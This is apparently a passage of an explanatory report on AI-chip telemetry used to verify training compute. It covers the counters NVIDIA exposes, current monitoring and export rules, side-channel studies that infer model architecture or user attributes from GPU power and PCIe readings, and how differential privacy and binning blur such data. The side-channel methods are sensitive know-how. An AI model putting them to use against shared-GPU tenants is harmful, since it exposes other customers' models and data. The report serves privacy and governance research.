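# Blurring AI chip telemetry: time-averaging, binning and differential-privacy noise

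## What does an AI chip report, and what would a verifier want to learn from it?

AI chips are processors for the large matrix multiplications that make up most of the arithmetic in a neural network. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and NVIDIA sells the majority. While a chip runs, it records its own power draw, temperature, memory use and similar quantities. These readings are called telemetry when the chip sends them to someone else. Data-centre engineers have long used telemetry to find overheating or failing parts. Researchers in AI governance have proposed that a regulator, a cloud provider or a foreign government could also use it to check how much computation went into training a company's model, without seeing the model itself.

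The same readings can reveal things the company has good reason to keep private, such as the design of the model and how well the company uses its hardware. Makers of operating systems and phone apps have a related problem with their customers' usage data, which they blur by averaging it over time, rounding it into ranges, or adding random noise. Whether this can work for AI chips depends on what the chips report, who receives the data, and what the recipient needs to find out. In this report, the operator runs the chips and is under scrutiny, and the verifier receives the data and checks a claim about the chips.

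### Nine numbers a second

NVIDIA's chips expose their basic readings through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML), a standard software interface. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine NVML counters once a second to test whether they could detect model training from these alone. Across nine GPU models, their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy.

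| Counter | Unit | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| GPU utilisation | % | Share of the last sampling interval in which the chip ran any program at all |
| Memory utilisation | % | Share of the interval in which programs read or wrote the chip's memory |
| Memory used | MB | Memory that programs currently occupy |
| Power draw | W | Electrical power |
| Temperature | °C | Heat of the chip |
| SM clock | MHz | Speed of the streaming multiprocessors, the blocks that do the arithmetic |
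| Memory clock | MHz | Speed of the memory |
| PCIe TX | MB/s | Data that the chip sends to its host server |
| PCIe RX | MB/s | Data that the chip receives from its host server |

None of the nine counts operations, which is what a verifier of training scale cares about. The first row is the easiest to misread. A chip that runs one small, badly written program without pause shows 100% there, although most of its arithmetic units may be idle. From here on, "utilisation" means the operations a chip performed as a share of the most it could have performed, and "percentage busy" means NVML's figure, so a cluster can be 100% busy at 35% utilisation.

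These counters exist on every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016, and Rahman and Tajdari found that polling them does not measurably slow the work. NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), a diagnostic tool, adds finer data on the activity of the tensor cores (the units that multiply matrices) and the traffic over NVLink, the fast connection between neighbouring chips. Tensor-core activity is much closer to true utilisation than the percentage busy.

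Profiling goes further and measures each small program, or kernel, as the chip executes it. WAVE, a monitoring scheme that Xu and colleagues published in 2026, reads 24 counters per kernel through NVIDIA's profiler, Nsight Compute. Rahman and Tajdari put its overhead at 1,200% to 5,300%, so an hour of work takes between 13 and 54 hours, which is too slow for a two-month training job. Continuous monitoring would realistically rely on NVML, perhaps with some data from DCGM.

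Rahman and Tajdari call the nine counters privacy-preserving because reading them requires no access to a model's weights, training data or hyperparameters (the settings the developer chose for training). The counters don't contain this information, but that leaves open what somebody could infer from, say, the amount of memory in use.

### Who receives the readings in late 2026

The operator sees the most telemetry. *NVIDIA launches Minerva to monitor sprawling AI factory GPU fleets* (Rojas, 2026) describes Minerva, a platform that NVIDIA announced on 22 October 2026. It combines telemetry from chips, network, storage, job schedulers and workloads, so that an engineer can trace a slow training job to the component at fault. Anything a verifier receives will be a small extract from a record like this.

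When a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider can also read the counters. Several governance proposals rely on this access. Heim and colleagues, quoted by Rahman and Tajdari, want providers to act as "record keepers, verifiers, and, in some cases, even enforcers". A developer that rents controls its own programs but not the server they run on, while a company that owns its data centre controls both, which makes its reports much harder to trust.

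The chip's manufacturer has recently become a third recipient of telemetry. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, described the first version of NVIDIA's fleet-monitoring software, which customers could choose to install. It collected utilisation, memory bandwidth, interconnect performance, power (including short spikes in load) and the physical location of each chip, but it could not switch a chip off. Jacobs thought it was unlikely to hinder smugglers, since they could decline to take part. NVIDIA made the product, now named Fleet Intelligence, generally available in May (NVIDIA, 2026). A small program on each server streams the telemetry to a cloud service that NVIDIA manages, and NVIDIA publishes the program's source code so that customers can audit it.

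On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, to use Fleet Intelligence, which had been optional (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and NVIDIA will use it to confirm the identity and location of chips during inspections by the US Commerce Department, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. NVIDIA has not disclosed any penalty for refusing. Its stated purpose is to catch diverted chips, but some operators must now use software that can also send power and utilisation readings from their data centres to an outside party.

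US legislation has moved more slowly and also concerns location. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447) in May 2025. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, in a version that does not force companies to build in tracking technology or remote shut-off. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips and allows periodic on-site audits to serve as that mechanism.

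The other candidates are attestations by companies and location signals that a chip sends in reply to a ping, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says people at NVIDIA told him privately that they could track the chips, though they put nothing in writing.

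The Act was still not law on 1 December 2026. Lawmakers were circulating draft language that would add parts of it to the annual defence bill (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Even if it passes, inspections, attestations and pings would establish where a chip is but not what it computes. Malaysia may come closer to the kind of telemetry this report covers. Its trade minister said in November that data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

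### The claim, and the two secrets

A verifier would want to confirm that the total computation used for training stays under an agreed threshold. Scher and Thiergart (2024) make this a policy goal in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* because the size of a training run is sometimes a proxy for the danger of the resulting model. Confirming that a developer has exceeded the threshold also matters, since the developer may then owe a regulator reports or safety tests.

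Legal thresholds for training compute have changed. From October 2023, US Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but the Trump administration rescinded it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's 2025 frontier-AI law sets its threshold at 10²⁶.

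One new American threshold resembles a ceiling on operations but limits computing capacity. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a Commerce Department rule, in effect since 19 November 2026, requires an export licence for advanced chips going to a data centre that will provide certain foreign companies, Chinese ones above all, with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The unit measures a chip's peak speed, weighted by the length of the numbers it handles. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, equates the limit with about 750 of NVIDIA's H100 chips. A verifier can check this limit by counting chips, whereas checking a ceiling on operations also requires knowing how long the chips ran and how heavily they were used.

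Against the verifier's interest stand the operator's secrets. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, ask for hardware that can produce verifiable reports of the "quantity of compute used". They also list, among the unsolved problems, how to keep such mechanisms from leaking intellectual property and trade secrets. Two secrets matter most for chip telemetry:

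- The model's architecture: how many layers it has, how large they are, and how the developer divides them among chips.
- The operator's training efficiency, in the sense of its utilisation. A company that gets more operations out of the same chips trains sooner and more cheaply than its rivals, and would rather they did not know by how much.

Efficiency has another side, how much capability a model gains from each operation. Chip counters have little to show about that.

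### An example cluster

A single made-up training run will serve for all the calculations from here on. An operator has 50,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is close to an H100's rate in 16-bit arithmetic. It trains one model on all of them for 66 days at 35% utilisation. The size is plausible, if a little modest: O'Gara and colleagues put the clusters of leading developers at more than 100,000 H100s. Sixty-six days are 5,702,400 seconds, so the run takes

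50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 5,702,400 ≈ 9.98 × 10²⁵ operations,

or about 10²⁶. In chip-hours (one chip in use for one hour) it takes 50,000 × 66 × 24 = 79.2 million. Nine counters at one reading a second would yield some 2.6 trillion numbers over the run.

A verifier can use chip-hours alone to put an upper limit on how much computation was done. At its peak a chip performs 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour, so 10²⁶ operations need at least 27.8 million chip-hours, however skilled the operator. Scher and Thiergart describe a procedure, called compute accounting, that relies on this kind of bound. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier checks the entries, and the operator then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run.

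The example cluster takes about 23 days to accumulate 27.8 million chip-hours. Until then, a verifier can rule out a run of 10²⁶ operations from the number of chips and the elapsed time alone. By day 66, those two figures are consistent with any total up to 2.85 × 10²⁶ operations. To narrow that range, the verifier needs evidence of how heavily the chips were used, which telemetry can provide.

Chips do not record which model they are working on, so the cluster's total compute is only an upper limit on any one run inside it. If the operator spreads a run over several clusters or providers, a tactic known as compute structuring, someone has to add the totals together to get an upper limit.

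### Blurring a dozen readings

Suppose one of the 50,000 chips reports its power draw for twelve seconds. The readings below are invented. The power drops every fourth second, as it might while the chips pause their arithmetic to exchange results.

| Second | Reading (W) | Bin (W) | Random draw (W) | Reading plus noise (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 690 | 500–750 | +80 | 770 |
| 2 | 700 | 500–750 | −120 | 580 |
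| 3 | 680 | 500–750 | +30 | 710 |
| 4 | 410 | 250–500 | +150 | 560 |
| 5 | 695 | 500–750 | −60 | 635 |
| 6 | 705 | 500–750 | −20 | 685 |
| 7 | 685 | 500–750 | +110 | 795 |
| 8 | 405 | 250–500 | +190 | 595 |
| 9 | 700 | 500–750 | −90 | 610 |
| 10 | 690 | 500–750 | +40 | 730 |
| 11 | 680 | 500–750 | −170 | 510 |
| 12 | 400 | 250–500 | +60 | 460 |
| Sum | 7,440 | 5,250 to 8,250 | +200 | 7,640 |

**Time-averaging** replaces many readings with their mean or sum over a longer interval. Here the operator would send one number, 620 watts, instead of twelve. This removes the dips and their four-second rhythm but preserves the total exactly, because 12 × 620 = 7,440.

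**Binning** means reporting only which of a few ranges a value falls in. With ranges 250 watts wide, the recipient cannot tell 680 from 705. The recipient can still see the rhythm, because every fourth reading falls in the lower bin, but can only place the total between 5,250 and 8,250. Taking the middle of each bin gives 6,750, about 9% too low.

**Adding noise** means adding a random number, positive or negative, to each reading before anyone else sees it. The random numbers in the table average 93 watts, ignoring sign, which is enough to hide the dips. The second reading, from a busy moment, now looks much like the fourth, from a pause. Because the positive and negative numbers partly cancel, the sum of the readings is off by less than 3%. The same cancellation means that a recipient with thousands of such cycles could average them and recover the rhythm the operator wanted to hide. Differential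 privacy is the mathematical theory of how large the random numbers must be for a stated degree of protection.

### From an exact total to the operator's utilisation

For the example cluster, time-averaging looks at first like the obvious choice. The operator could average over all 66 days and all 50,000 chips, convert the result into operations, and hand over a single total, from which nobody could read a rhythm or a layer. But the calculation that produced the total also runs backwards:

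utilisation = total operations ÷ (chips × peak rate × seconds) = 9.98 × 10²⁵ ÷ 2.85 × 10²⁶ = 35%.

The manufacturer prints the chip's peak rate on the data sheet. Export licences, import declarations and NVIDIA's own inventory are making the number of chips hard to hide, and a site's power bill shows when a large run starts and ends. A verifier who receives an exact total can therefore work out the operator's average utilisation. A rival that learns this figure and itself reaches 45% utilisation would know that it could have done the same run in 51 days with 61.6 million chip-hours.

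An error in the total causes the same percentage error in utilisation. If the operator blurs the total by 10% either way, the verifier can place utilisation between 31.5% and 38.5%, but cannot tell whether this run crossed 10²⁶, because the run ended a fraction of a percent below that threshold.

A yes-or-no answer can also leak information, depending on the threshold. Someone who knows the chips and the dates, and learns only that the run stayed below 10²⁶, can work out that utilisation was under 35.1%. If the verifier had asked about 10²⁵ instead, the answer "above" would imply only that utilisation exceeded 3.5%, which anyone would already assume of a cluster in serious use.

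## What can be learned about a model from ordinary chip readings?

An exact total reveals the operator's utilisation but nothing about the architecture of its model. Second-by-second readings may reveal the architecture too. Security researchers call such readings a side channel, meaning a physical by-product of computing, such as power or heat, that lets someone infer what a machine is doing without seeing its data. Most of their work on GPUs concerns strangers who rent parts of the same chip and might spy on each other. A verifier would receive many of the same readings, so the results are relevant here, though the settings differ.

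### Eight public models on one chip

The most direct test, in *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025), was on transformers, the kind of neural network behind nearly all language models. A transformer is a stack of similar layers, each with several attention heads that compute how parts of the input relate to one another. The numbers of layers and heads are basic facts of a model's design.

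In one scenario, a cloud provider divides a GPU among several customers with Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), an NVIDIA feature that gives each customer a separate share of the arithmetic units and memory. But the card has only one set of power and temperature sensors. Any customer can read them through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML) without administrator rights, and the readings partly reflect what the other customers are running.

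Chaudhuri and colleagues recorded the power and temperature of an NVIDIA A40, a data-centre GPU, while it ran inference, which means using a trained model to produce outputs. They took readings seven times a second for 120 seconds and collected 100 such traces per model, letting the card settle at 28 °C before each one. They then trained a small neural network on 80% of the traces and tested it on the rest.

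| Models | Question | Possible answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 public language models | Which family? | 4 | 95% at best, 89% on average |
| T5 language models | How many heads? | 4 | 100% |
| Meta language models | How many layers? | 2 | 100% |
| 8 public image models | Which family? | 4 | 91.25% at best, 84.75% on average |
| 9 custom language models | How many heads? | 4 | 100% |
| Custom models with 16 heads | How many layers? | 4 | 96.25% |

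Four of the eight public language models belong to the T5 family, so a program that always answered "T5" would be right half the time. The classifier may also have earned its perfect score on heads by recognising overall model size instead, because the four T5 models have 8, 12, 16 and 32 heads and differ in size as well.

Running other work on the same card did little to hide the model. With a matrix multiplication running alongside, the classifier still identified the model's family 89.25% of the time on average, and running three or four processes at once lowered the accuracy only slightly. To show how a thief could use this information, Chaudhuri and colleagues built a substitute for a public German-to-English translation model, knowing only its layers and heads. The substitute's translations scored about 93 out of 100 for similarity to the original's.

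The researchers reported the problem to NVIDIA before publishing. NVIDIA offered to acknowledge them on its product security page and to advise customers there to disable telemetry for sensitive uses such as MIG and confidential computing (a mode in which the chip shields a customer's data from the server's owner). It also said it was cautiously evaluating how much more telemetry it could safely expose.

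Disabling telemetry protects one tenant from another but leaves a verifier with nothing to check. Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest the milder remedy of restricting the power and temperature sensors to administrators and letting ordinary users see only figures such as utilisation and memory use. That doesn't solve the verifier's problem either, because memory use is directly related to the size of a model.

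### Why power follows size

A chip draws more power when more of its transistors switch. A small model works with small matrices, which leave many of the arithmetic units idle, and the chip often waits for the server to send more work. A larger model keeps more of the chip busy for more of the time, so it draws more power.

Chaudhuri and colleagues first saw the effect on a laptop GPU running a small translation model of their own. While the model read the input sentence, power rose to about 6 watts. While it wrote the translation, power climbed in steps to about 20 watts, because the model had to process all the words it had already written to produce each new one. Models with more layers produced more steps and reached up to 30 watts. An older type of image-recognition network drew a steady 27.5 watts. On the A40, which ran inferences back to back for two minutes, overall power draw and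 how fast the card warmed up differed between models.

The staircase seen in inference would not appear in a large training run, because a model in training processes all the words of a text at once. An operator that trains on 50,000 chips also chooses settings that keep every chip busy, so power stays near the chip's limit whatever the size of the model. Power may still dip once per training step, since in each step the chips process a batch of text, exchange results and update the model.

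Suppose that the dips in the twelve invented readings mark the ends of training steps on the example cluster. Each step then lasts four seconds and takes

50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 4 = 7 × 10¹⁹ operations.

As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers in a model) for every token (a word or piece of a word). Dividing by six gives

parameters × tokens per step ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹.

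A model with a trillion parameters would process about 12 million tokens per step, and one with 500 billion parameters about 23 million. The rhythm alone cannot distinguish these cases, but it limits the possible combinations of parameter count and tokens per step, which would help a well-informed rival. The calculation also needs the 35%, which the rival can get from an exact total.

*Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) reports that NVML's power reading is a one-second average and cannot separate short phases of inference. If the pause in the example lasted a tenth of a second rather than a full second, the reading would fall by about 29 watts instead of 290. Polling the counter seven times a second would mostly return overlapping averages.

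### Which counter bears on which secret

Memory use has the simplest connection to a model's design. A parameter stored as a 16-bit number takes two bytes, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs at least 140 gigabytes, which is more than one 80-gigabyte H100 can hold. A model seen running on two such chips therefore has at most 80 billion parameters at that precision. This is only an upper limit, because programs that serve models often reserve most of the chip's memory at the start, whether or not they need it. The limit is looser still in training, because the chips also hold gradients, intermediate results and the running averages that the training algorithm keeps, and a large cluster usually holds many copies of the model. Adding up memory across the 50,000 example chips would give almost no information about the size of one copy.

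The percentage of time a chip is busy reveals very little about a model's architecture, because it stays near 100% for any model that keeps the chip occupied. When it drops for seconds at a time, something has stalled, perhaps because a part failed or the model was slow to save to disk. These drops show how smoothly, and so how efficiently, the operator runs its cluster.

Link traffic can reveal more. In *Veiled Pathways*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues considered a model too large for its share of GPU memory, so the server had to keep sending parts of it to the chip over the PCIe connection. The timing and volume of these transfers depend on how large the parts are and how often the chip reuses them. Using only NVML's count of PCIe traffic, read every 20 milliseconds from a different MIG partition, a classifier identified which of twelve small language models was running with 93.75% accuracy,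 compared with about 8% for guessing. Keeping the whole model in GPU memory avoids this leak.

Miao and colleagues also report one of the few results on training. They trained four image-recognition networks on chips with a dedicated unit for decoding JPEG pictures, whose usage any user can read through NVML. The decoder's usage fell as the number of layers rose, because a more complex network spends longer on each picture and needs new ones less often. Usage also peaked when the program tested the network after each pass through the data, which showed how long each pass took. A language model has no pictures to decode, and its text takes up so few bytes that the same signal would be very faint.

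Traffic between neighbouring chips depends partly on how the developer divided the model among them. Rahman and Tajdari report that, for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, their classifier learned to recognise the exchanges typical of fully sharded training, in which each chip stores a slice of the model and fetches the other slices when it needs them. None of their nine counters measures the NVLink connection that carries these exchanges, so the classifier must have detected the pattern indirectly, perhaps through power draw.

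| Reading | What it bears on in the architecture | What it bears on in efficiency | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory used | Upper limit on the model's size | How fully the operator packs its chips | No test of size on large models |
| Power and temperature | Overall size of small models; length of a training step | Length and depth of pauses | 17 language and 8 image models, all in inference |
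| Percentage busy | Almost nothing | Long stalls | Contributes to detecting training |
| PCIe traffic | Size and reuse of the parts of a model that move between server and chip | Time spent waiting for data | 12 small language models, in inference |
| NVLink traffic (DCGM, not NVML) | How the developer divided the model among chips | Time spent exchanging results | Recognition of sharded training, not of its details |

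An operator that sends all of these readings together reveals more than any one of them would alone. Memory use limits how large the model could be, the rhythm of the readings relates its size to the number of tokens per step, and traffic narrows down how the chips share the work.

### Recognising a model and describing one

In the experiments by Chaudhuri and colleagues and by Miao and colleagues, the classifier was trained on traces of every model it might have to identify. Such a classifier divides all its confidence among the candidates on its list, so it cannot output "none of these". If the custom 16-head model had had 40 layers, the *Energon* classifier would still have output 12, 24, 32 or 48.

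Describing an unfamiliar model is much harder than picking one from a short list. Four yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one of twelve candidates. But even a modest range of designs, with 100 options for the number of layers, 50 for their width, 20 for the number of attention heads and 20 for the size of the remaining blocks, gives two million combinations, and singling one out takes 21 questions. Real designs follow conventions that reduce the number of possibilities, but they also involve choices not counted here.

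The two tasks also expose different secrets. Recognising a public model reveals which model the customer chose, but its design was already public. The operator in the example cluster is training a model that no outsider has seen or has a reference trace of.

Newer work covers more recent models but still identifies them from a fixed list. *PAGE404* (2026) identified models including Llama and Qwen3, from a list of 20, on NVIDIA's GH200, a processor that combines a GPU with a CPU. It used the delay when the processor moves blocks of memory between the GPU and the CPU, which is not an NVML reading. The classifier was trained on traces from one machine and tested on traces from another with a different version of NVIDIA's driver, but both sets covered the same 20 models.

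Testing on a second machine matters because the same program may produce dissimilar traces on different chips. Rahman and Tajdari trained their detector on a single consumer card, and its accuracy on data-centre chips often fell below 50%, even though it only had to tell training from other work. Chaudhuri and colleagues trained and tested on the same type of card.

Researchers have come closer to describing an unknown network by using finer signals. Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2022 study in which Maia and colleagues inferred a network's topology from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable. A probe outside the chip can take millions of samples a second, while NVML updates its readings only tens of times a second, according to *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026). Describing a model may become possible at some rate between these two, but nobody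 seems to have established which. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have reconstructed the design of an unseen model from NVML readings alone, or to have tried it on a training run across thousands of chips.

The lack of a published attack is weak reassurance for an operator. It may only mean that few people have tried, since academic groups rarely have access to a frontier training run. A method that only recognizes known models can also roughly describe an unfamiliar one if the attacker records enough candidates to compare it with. The nine custom models in *Energon* were already a small grid of layer and head counts, and a finer grid would give closer answers. Recording a grid like this for frontier-sized models would take a large cluster and engineers who know how such models are usually built, and the operator's main competitors have both.

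### What "content-agnostic" covers

Rahman and Tajdari describe NVML readings as "content-agnostic" and therefore "privacy-preserving". They argue that many objections to monitoring AI developers come from the need to inspect proprietary information, and that their classifier can tell whether a GPU is training a model "without any access to the semantic content being processed". This is correct as a description of what the classifier can access.

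How much a recipient could infer from chip readings depends on the secret. In *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, a survey of side-channel attacks, Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025) sort the targets into a model's architecture, its parameters and its inputs.

NVML readings do not appear to expose a model's parameters. The survey describes attacks that recovered weights from GPUs, but the attackers measured electromagnetic emissions close to the chip, which reveal far more detail than one power figure per second. A frontier model has hundreds of billions of parameters or more, while all nine counters produce only nine numbers a second.

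Ordinary chip readings can reveal some information about a model's inputs. In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a model that keeps a running numerical summary of a conversation. The summary affects which of the model's sub-networks handle later requests, even when those requests contain nothing private. Using more sub-networks takes longer, which changes when the chip's power falls. The researchers used an ordinary account to read the whole card's power through NVML, and from those readings they estimated the ages of 60 invented users with an average error of 9.64 years, compared with 11.33 years for always guessing the median age.

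That gain is small, and it depended on favourable conditions. Fu and colleagues used a small model they knew, and they could send repeated requests to each user's session and calibrate against sessions with known contents. *MoEcho* (2025) reports related leaks in mixture-of-experts models, which pass each token to only a few of their sub-networks. GPU performance counters closely track how much work each sub-network receives, which lets an attacker infer facts about a user's prompt.

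Architecture is the least protected of the three, and "privacy-preserving" is most likely to mislead here. Rahman and Tajdari tested whether the readings reveal training, but not whether they reveal design. Xu and colleagues use the same word for WAVE, their slower kernel-level monitor, which observes architecture on purpose. Its subtitle, on the code page sept-usc's *Wave*, is "Leveraging Architecture Observation for Privacy-Preserving Model Oversight". Since the tool observes architecture, "privacy" must refer to the weights and the users' text. Rahman and Tajdari report that WAVE distinguishes kinds of inference workload with 87 to 93% accuracy.

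*Privacy-Preserving Performance Profiling of In-The-Wild GPUs* (2025) proposes that chip designers collect performance counters from customers' GPUs. It treats this collection as needing privacy protection because the counters can reveal which application is running. The chip designer would receive the data, as NVIDIA does through its fleet software.

Customers' inputs matter even when a verifier only wants to check the scale of training, because the verifier also needs readings from chips that supposedly serve customers, to confirm that no training is hidden among them. Fu and colleagues advise cloud operators that divide a GPU among customers to treat the whole card's power readings as the customers' data. On the A100 they tested, a process without administrator rights, confined to one small MIG partition, could still read the whole card's power.

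## How do operating systems and apps collect usage data privately?

The makers of Windows, Chrome and the iPhone collect telemetry to learn which apps people use, which settings malware has changed and which new words a keyboard fails to recognise. They would rather not keep records of what each customer typed or ran, because customers would resent it and privacy laws restrict it. In 2014 Google published a method for collecting such data without keeping those records. Apple announced its own in 2016, and Microsoft put one into Windows in 2017. All three rely on differential privacy.

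### What ε guarantees

Take any procedure that uses some randomness to turn data into an output. It satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one unit of protection, and for any set R of possible outputs,

P(output from D is in R) ≤ e^ε × P(output from D′ is in R).

The unit of protection is the piece of data whose change the noise must hide, such as one person's answer or one device's report. Whatever the recipient sees would have been almost as likely if that piece of data had been different. A larger ε (epsilon) lets the two probabilities differ more. At ε = 0 they must be equal, so the output cannot depend on the data at all.

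| ε | Largest ratio between the two probabilities (e^ε) | How sure a recipient can become, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 62% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 4 | 55 | 98% |
| 16 | 8.9 million | 99.99999% |

The last column applies to a recipient who has narrowed someone's data down to two possible values and thinks them equally likely. For a single report, the bound on the ratio holds whatever the recipient already knows, as Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova explain in *RAPPOR* (2014). They report that ε ranges from 0.01 to 10 in the research literature, or from very strong protection to almost none.

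For numbers, the standard way to satisfy the definition is to add a random draw from the Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. How large the draws must be depends on the sensitivity, the most that the published figure can change when one unit of protection changes. Suppose a company wants to publish how many of 1,000 PCs ran a certain program today, and the unit is one PC. One PC can move the count by at most 1, so the sensitivity is 1. A Laplace distribution with scale b has a density proportional to e^(−|z|/b) at distance z from its centre. Moving the centre by 1 therefore changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^(1/b), and this equals e^ε when b = 1/ε. The general rule is

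scale of the noise = sensitivity ÷ ε.

The standard deviation, which measures the typical error, is 1.41 times the scale. The published count is typically off by one or two PCs at ε = 1 and by about 14 at ε = 0.1. If the company asks how many minutes the 1,000 PCs spent in the program, one PC can change the total by 1,440, the number of minutes in a day. At ε = 1, the standard deviation is then about 2,000 minutes, or 2 minutes per PC.

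Some quantities, such as the money a person spends in shops, have no natural upper limit. Unless the collector limits how much one person can contribute, no finite amount of noise can hide that person's contribution, as Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues note in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025), which describes a Google system. The collector has to choose a ceiling and reduce every larger value to it. A low ceiling requires less noise but makes the total too small.

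Adding a number makes little sense when the answer is yes or no. For such questions survey researchers devised randomised response in the 1960s. Erlingsson and colleagues illustrate it with the question of whether someone belongs to the Communist party. The respondent flips a coin in secret and tells the truth if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the respondent flips again and lets the second coin decide between "yes" and "no". A member then answers "yes" 75% of the time and a non-member 25% of the time. The ratio is 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. The survey can still recover the true share of members:

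share of members = 2 × (share of "yes" answers − 0.25).

If 35% of respondents answer "yes", about 20% are members.

### Why repeated reports weaken the protection

The respondent's protection weakens each time they answer the same question with new coin flips. Erlingsson and colleagues calculate that if one person answers "yes" 75 times out of 100, the chance that the true answer is "no" is about 1.4 × 10⁻²⁴. The coin flips cancel out over many answers, just as random noise on power readings cancels out over many cycles.

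Under differential privacy's composition rule, the total ε over several reports is at most the sum of their separate values, so a hundred reports at ε = 1 can have a total ε of up to 100. Microsoft Research's *Collecting telemetry data privately* describes the guarantee at such a total as usually too weak to be reasonable. The sum is a worst case, and when the reports concern unrelated facts, the recipient learns little about each one. But usage data arrives every day and mostly concerns habits that hardly change, which is close to the worst case.

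### Who adds the noise

In the local model, each device adds noise to its data before sending it, so the collector never holds a true value. In the central model, devices send their true values to a trusted collector, who adds noise only to the result. Cormode and Markov (2021) prefer the local model in *Bit-efficient Numerical Aggregation and Stronger Privacy for Trust in Federated Analytics* because the central model typically requires every device to disclose its true value.

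The local model is much less accurate than the central model because each device must add enough noise to hide its own value. These independent errors partly cancel in an average over n devices, and the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many devices. In the central model, the collector adds noise once, to the average. One device can change that average by at most 1/n of the range of possible values, so the noise shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

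### One bit from each PC

Microsoft's method for Windows uses the local model. Ding, Kulkarni and Yekhanin (2017), in *Collecting Telemetry Data Privately*, describe how it estimates the average number of seconds that people spend in an app. Windows collects the data every six hours, so a PC's true value x lies between 0 and m = 21,600 seconds. The PC does not send x. It sends one bit, a 1 or a 0, and picks it at random with

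P(send 1) = 1/(e^ε + 1) + (x/m) × (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1).

At ε = 1, a PC sends a 1 with probability 26.9% if its owner never opened the app, 34.6% if the app was open for one hour, and 73.1% if it was open for the full six hours. The highest and lowest of these probabilities differ by a factor of e, as do the highest and lowest probabilities of sending a 0, so a single bit satisfies the definition with ε = 1.

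Microsoft collects one bit b from each of n devices and calculates

estimated average = (m/n) × the sum over all devices of [b × (e^ε + 1) − 1]/(e^ε − 1).

At ε = 1, this formula counts every 1 as 9.5 hours and every 0 as minus 3.5 hours. Neither value is possible in a six-hour window, and only the average over many devices is meaningful. If 346,000 out of a million PCs send a 1, the estimate is 0.346 × 9.5 − 0.654 × 3.5, or about one hour.

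The same formula also bounds the error. The standard deviation of a random bit is at most 1/2, and the estimator multiplies it by m(e + 1)/(e − 1), or 2.16m. Averaging over n devices divides it by √n, so the typical error is at most 1.08 × m/√n.

| Devices | One-bit method, error as share of range | The same error on a six-hour counter | Trusted collector with Laplace noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15% | 55 minutes | 2.8% |
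| 1,000 | 3.4% | 12 minutes | 0.14% |
| 10,000 | 1.1% | 4 minutes | 0.014% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.11% | 23 seconds | 0.00014% |

All the figures are for ε = 1. With a million PCs, Microsoft can measure the use of an app to within half a minute. With 50 PCs, it could hardly tell an app that people use for an hour from one that nobody opens. Ding and colleagues also tested their method on a month of real usage data, with between 300,000 and 3 million people. Its error was consistently smaller than when each device added Laplace noise to its own value.

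### Rounding and stored answers

Four reports a day at ε = 1 would add up to a total ε of 1,460 in a year. To avoid this, each PC works out its random answers once, stores them, and sends the same bit whenever its usage is the same, so Microsoft learns nothing new from the repeats. Google's RAPPOR had already used this technique, called memoization.

But usage rarely repeats to the second. If a PC stored a separate answer for every possible value, 3,600 seconds on one day and 3,607 on the next would produce two independent random bits, and after enough days Microsoft could average out the noise almost as well as if the PC had stored nothing. The PC therefore has to round its usage to a coarse grid first. Ordinary rounding would distort the result, because if everyone's usage lay just above the same grid point and every PC rounded it to the middle of the interval, the estimate would be off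 by nearly half a grid step, however many PCs took part.

Ding and colleagues solve this by making each PC round differently:

1. The designers choose a grid step s. They suggest a large one, such as a twentieth of the range or even the whole range.
2. During set-up, each PC draws a random whole number α between 0 and s − 1 and keeps it.
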